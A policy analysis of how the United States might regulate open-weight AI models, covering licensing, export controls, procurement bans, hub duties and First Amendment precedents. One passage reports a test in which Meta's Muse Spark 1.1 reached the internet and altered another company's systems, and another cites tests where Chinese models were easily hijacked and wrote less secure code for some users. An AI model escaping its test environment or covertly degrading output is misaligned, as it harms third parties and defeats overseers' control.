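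In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are published, since the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese army. He also fears misuse, for which he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones. However, he sees no point in banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He asks instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of capable models, open or closed.

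The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories expect defenders to benefit, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in supports them. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Neither side has measured which effect is larger. Amodei wants testing to settle the question, but a test of how much a model helps attackers doesn't show how much it helps defenders.

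### Who profits from open weights

Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers. The Manhattan Institute's policy brief *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer such a model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. These signatories lose nothing when a model is free, because customers still have to pay someone to run it.

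OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, although they sell access to closed models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questions how genuine this support is. The day before the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided directly opposing a ban on Chinese models but made it clear to journalists that he did not support one.

Anthropic also sells access to closed models, and it did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejects the accusation that the company wanted to shield its business from competition. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites a source close to the administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated one. But the controls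 he supports on chips and distillation would also help Anthropic commercially by slowing its Chinese competitors.

Each side's most credible statements go against its own interests. Companies that profit from open weights concede that developers can't control them after release, and a company that competes with free models concedes that banning their use would not stop attackers.

### The review that leaves out open models

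The June executive order had told federal agencies to design a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. On 4 August officials showed the resulting framework to the leading companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. A review can last up to 30 days, during which the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires high-security storage and detailed logs.

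The framework excludes open models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders don't know its thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access. Officials told the industry they were considering extending the review to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

A voluntary review was never likely to work on Chinese laboratories, which have little reason to seek the American government's favour. The policy adviser Joseph Hoefer said it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But the review also excludes American open-weight models (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026).

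MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a security test in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet, because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense for publishing the weights to exempt version 1.2 from the scrutiny that a closed model would get.

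The exclusion is also backwards because a developer can still correct a fault that reviewers missed in a closed model after release, but cannot correct it in downloaded copies of an open one. One reason for the exclusion is that the administration wants American open models to rival Chinese ones. The policy researcher Martijn Rasser, quoted by TechCentral.ie, objects that a framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

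### Licensing and testing before release

Under a licensing scheme, Alder 2's developer would have to apply to an agency before publishing the weights, and the agency could refuse. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests existing templates, including aircraft type certification and staged drug approval. The agency could demand evidence about how Alder 2 behaves after someone removes its refusals. It could also set conditions, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data.

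A licence requirement for publishing model weights would bind only developers within reach of American law, so a laboratory in Beijing could publish without one. Unless modified versions also needed a licence, anyone could add a dangerous ability to a licensed model and publish the result. If they did need one, thousands of hobbyists and small firms would have to apply.

Congress or the Commerce Department could instead end the exemption for published weights and require an export licence for them. An article in Just Security argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights. That would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

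Compulsory testing can be almost equivalent to licensing or much weaker, depending on what happens when a model fails. MacCarthy would ban models that fail. Amodei's statement does not specify a consequence. If the developer only has to publish the results, the rule is close to California's SB 53.

A common objection is that testing an open-weight model is pointless because other people will remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models. This is true but a weak answer, because the provider may notice and can close the account. A better answer is to test the model after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result then still holds when someone removes them from the published copy, unless someone later finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

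Testing requirements, like licensing, would not reach models developed abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has its own interest in preventing them.

### Listing foreign developers

Just before the industry letter appeared, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Exporters need a licence to supply American goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List.

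Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy chips. It would not by itself stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3, because the list restricts exports and a download is an import. Treasury sanctions could go further and forbid dealings with the company, but it is unclear how they would apply to a file that Moonshot gives away. American sanctions law also protects "informational materials", the protection Legion LegalTech invoked in its lawsuit over Fable.

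Distillation may also matter less than officials assumed. Dean Ball, who had argued for regulating AI developers as companies and now works at OpenAI, doubted it could explain Kimi K3's performance. Amodei, by contrast, says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

A listed developer can try to buy chips through intermediaries or rent them in another country. The Commerce Department has acted against both. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also extends chip licence requirements to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

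Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips fit that argument because developers need them before they have any weights to publish. Chip controls can delay Kimi K3's successor, but they don't restrict K3 itself. To restrict a model that is already public, the government would have to act on the companies that distribute or run it, or on customers the government can instruct.

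### Barring Chinese models from government work

The federal government can set rules for its own suppliers more easily than for other companies. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American ones. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models. DoorDash had signed the July letter. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

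The concern here is that a model may harm the organisation using it, whereas testing and licensing are mostly meant to stop people from using a model to harm others. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, and several of the Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) worries about dependence on Chinese companies, because they give the weights away and sell the products around them.

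A procurement ban suits this concern because contractors are easy to identify and want to keep their contracts, but it would not affect a criminal with a copy of Kimi K3. Many violations would probably be accidental. A contractor might buy software from an American start-up without knowing that the start-up had fine-tuned Qwen and renamed it. The government would have to require suppliers to disclose which models their products are derived from, and decide whether the ban covers models distilled from Chinese ones.

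### Duties on hubs and cloud providers

Critics of a ban on dangerous weights argue that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so the ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people still get weights from a hub such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can bind all of these companies. Governments also ban guns and child abuse images without expecting perfect obedience.

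How much this would achieve depends on the size of the model. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as 27 billion. If users compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, a common technique, the files take up:

- Kimi K3: 2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes
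- Qwen3.8-27B: 27 × 10⁹ × 0.5 = 1.35 × 10¹⁰ bytes, or 13.5 gigabytes

Running K3 at a useful speed takes a large group of specialised chips, which most people would have to rent, but the Qwen model fits on a good gaming graphics card. A duty on cloud providers could therefore hinder casual and moderately determined users of the largest models, until somebody distils the dangerous ability into a small model.

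Hubs could remove a banned file when they receive a report, much as British law will expect of a site storing an abuse-image model. Automatic detection is harder, because changing a single weight changes the file's digital fingerprint. Alibaba also put its Qwen model on ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Many cloud customers rent a bare machine and load their own software, so the provider would have to inspect the machine to find out which model it is running. A hospital or bank would have good reason to refuse such an inspection.

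Some opponents of export controls still prefer rules for companies that provide access to models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that these companies are often best positioned to act, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise emphasises cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring. Such rules work when a company serves the model to customers, but they don't cover people with private copies or foreign data centres, the latter of which MacCarthy considers the real gap. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, backed by a requirement that any model sold in the United States comply with American safety rules.

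### A safe harbour in return for open releases

The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return for this protection, a laboratory should commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

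This would bind only laboratories that chose to claim the protection, and a laboratory that feared cheap competition more than antitrust suits could decline. A laboratory that joined could still publish a barely useful model, so the law would need to define "capable", perhaps as a maximum lag behind the laboratory's best closed model. The schedule could also pressure evaluators, because each failed test would delay a release that developers were waiting for.

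The plan appeals on safety grounds because models would be evaluated before publication and developers would have a reason to accept the evaluation. It would also put more capable weights into circulation, which is meant to draw users away from Chinese models. Criminals would presumably choose whichever model served them best. The safe harbour covers only antitrust law, so a developer could still be sued if someone used its published model to cause harm.

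### Are weights speech?

If publishing model weights is speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires permission before a person may speak. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his source code was expressive because cryptographers use code to explain ideas. It also held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew this ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley*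 (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is expressive.

Treating code as speech does not make it immune from regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), a court refused to strike down the same law entirely, as a computer science professor and an inventor had asked. They had dropped their claims about their own projects, so the ruling left open whether the law can be unconstitutional in a particular case.

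Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. A cryptographer could learn Bernstein's method by reading his program, but nobody learns an idea by reading Alder 2's 500 billion numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

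An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech". This argument has some merit, since the bytes of a film are also unreadable and banning the file would ban the film. But a film carries its makers' message, while a language model's output may not. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject. That article accepts that the First Amendment has some bearing on weights and outputs, but does not accept that it rules out safety laws.

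The reason for refusing a licence could matter as much as the legal status of weights. If an agency refuses because a model can break into networks unaided, it is regulating what the model does, as in the DVD case. If it refuses because the model explains certain biology too well, it comes closer to restricting information. A compute threshold does not depend on content, so it may be the easiest test to defend in court, although it is a poor measure of danger. Restrictions on Chinese weights would also affect Americans who want to receive them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only if the addressee requested it.

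Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. These could resemble the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor who wanted to stop a film had to act quickly, go to court and prove the case there, and the court had to decide promptly. In other cases the Court has required definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence at will.

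For Alder 2, this would require the agency to publish its criteria and run its tests within a fixed time. It would then have to let the developer release the weights or persuade a judge that they were too dangerous. This procedure would address much of what Anthropic objected to in the June order. It would be harder to reconcile with the federal review's secret criteria, because a developer can't challenge a threshold it hasn't seen. Thorough testing could also take longer than a court would allow.

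### The position in December 2026

No federal law required developers to get a licence or run a safety test before publishing weights. The developer of Alder 2 would have had to publish a transparency report under California's SB 53, but could then have released the model to everyone.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review before release | Developers of closed models that volunteer | Agreed with companies in August, unpublished |
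| Licences for chips in data centres serving Chinese companies | Exporters and data centre operators | In force since 19 November |
| Licence or compulsory test before publishing weights | Developers | Proposed |
| Sanctions or listing over distillation | Chinese developers and those who deal with them | Threatened by officials in July |
| Bar on Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure | Contractors and infrastructure operators | Recommended by the House chairs |
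| Ban on hosting models that fail a safety test | Hubs and cloud providers | Proposed |
| Antitrust safe harbour in return for open releases | Laboratories that claim it | Proposed |

On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the group argues this access benefits businesses in every sector, partly by lowering AI costs.
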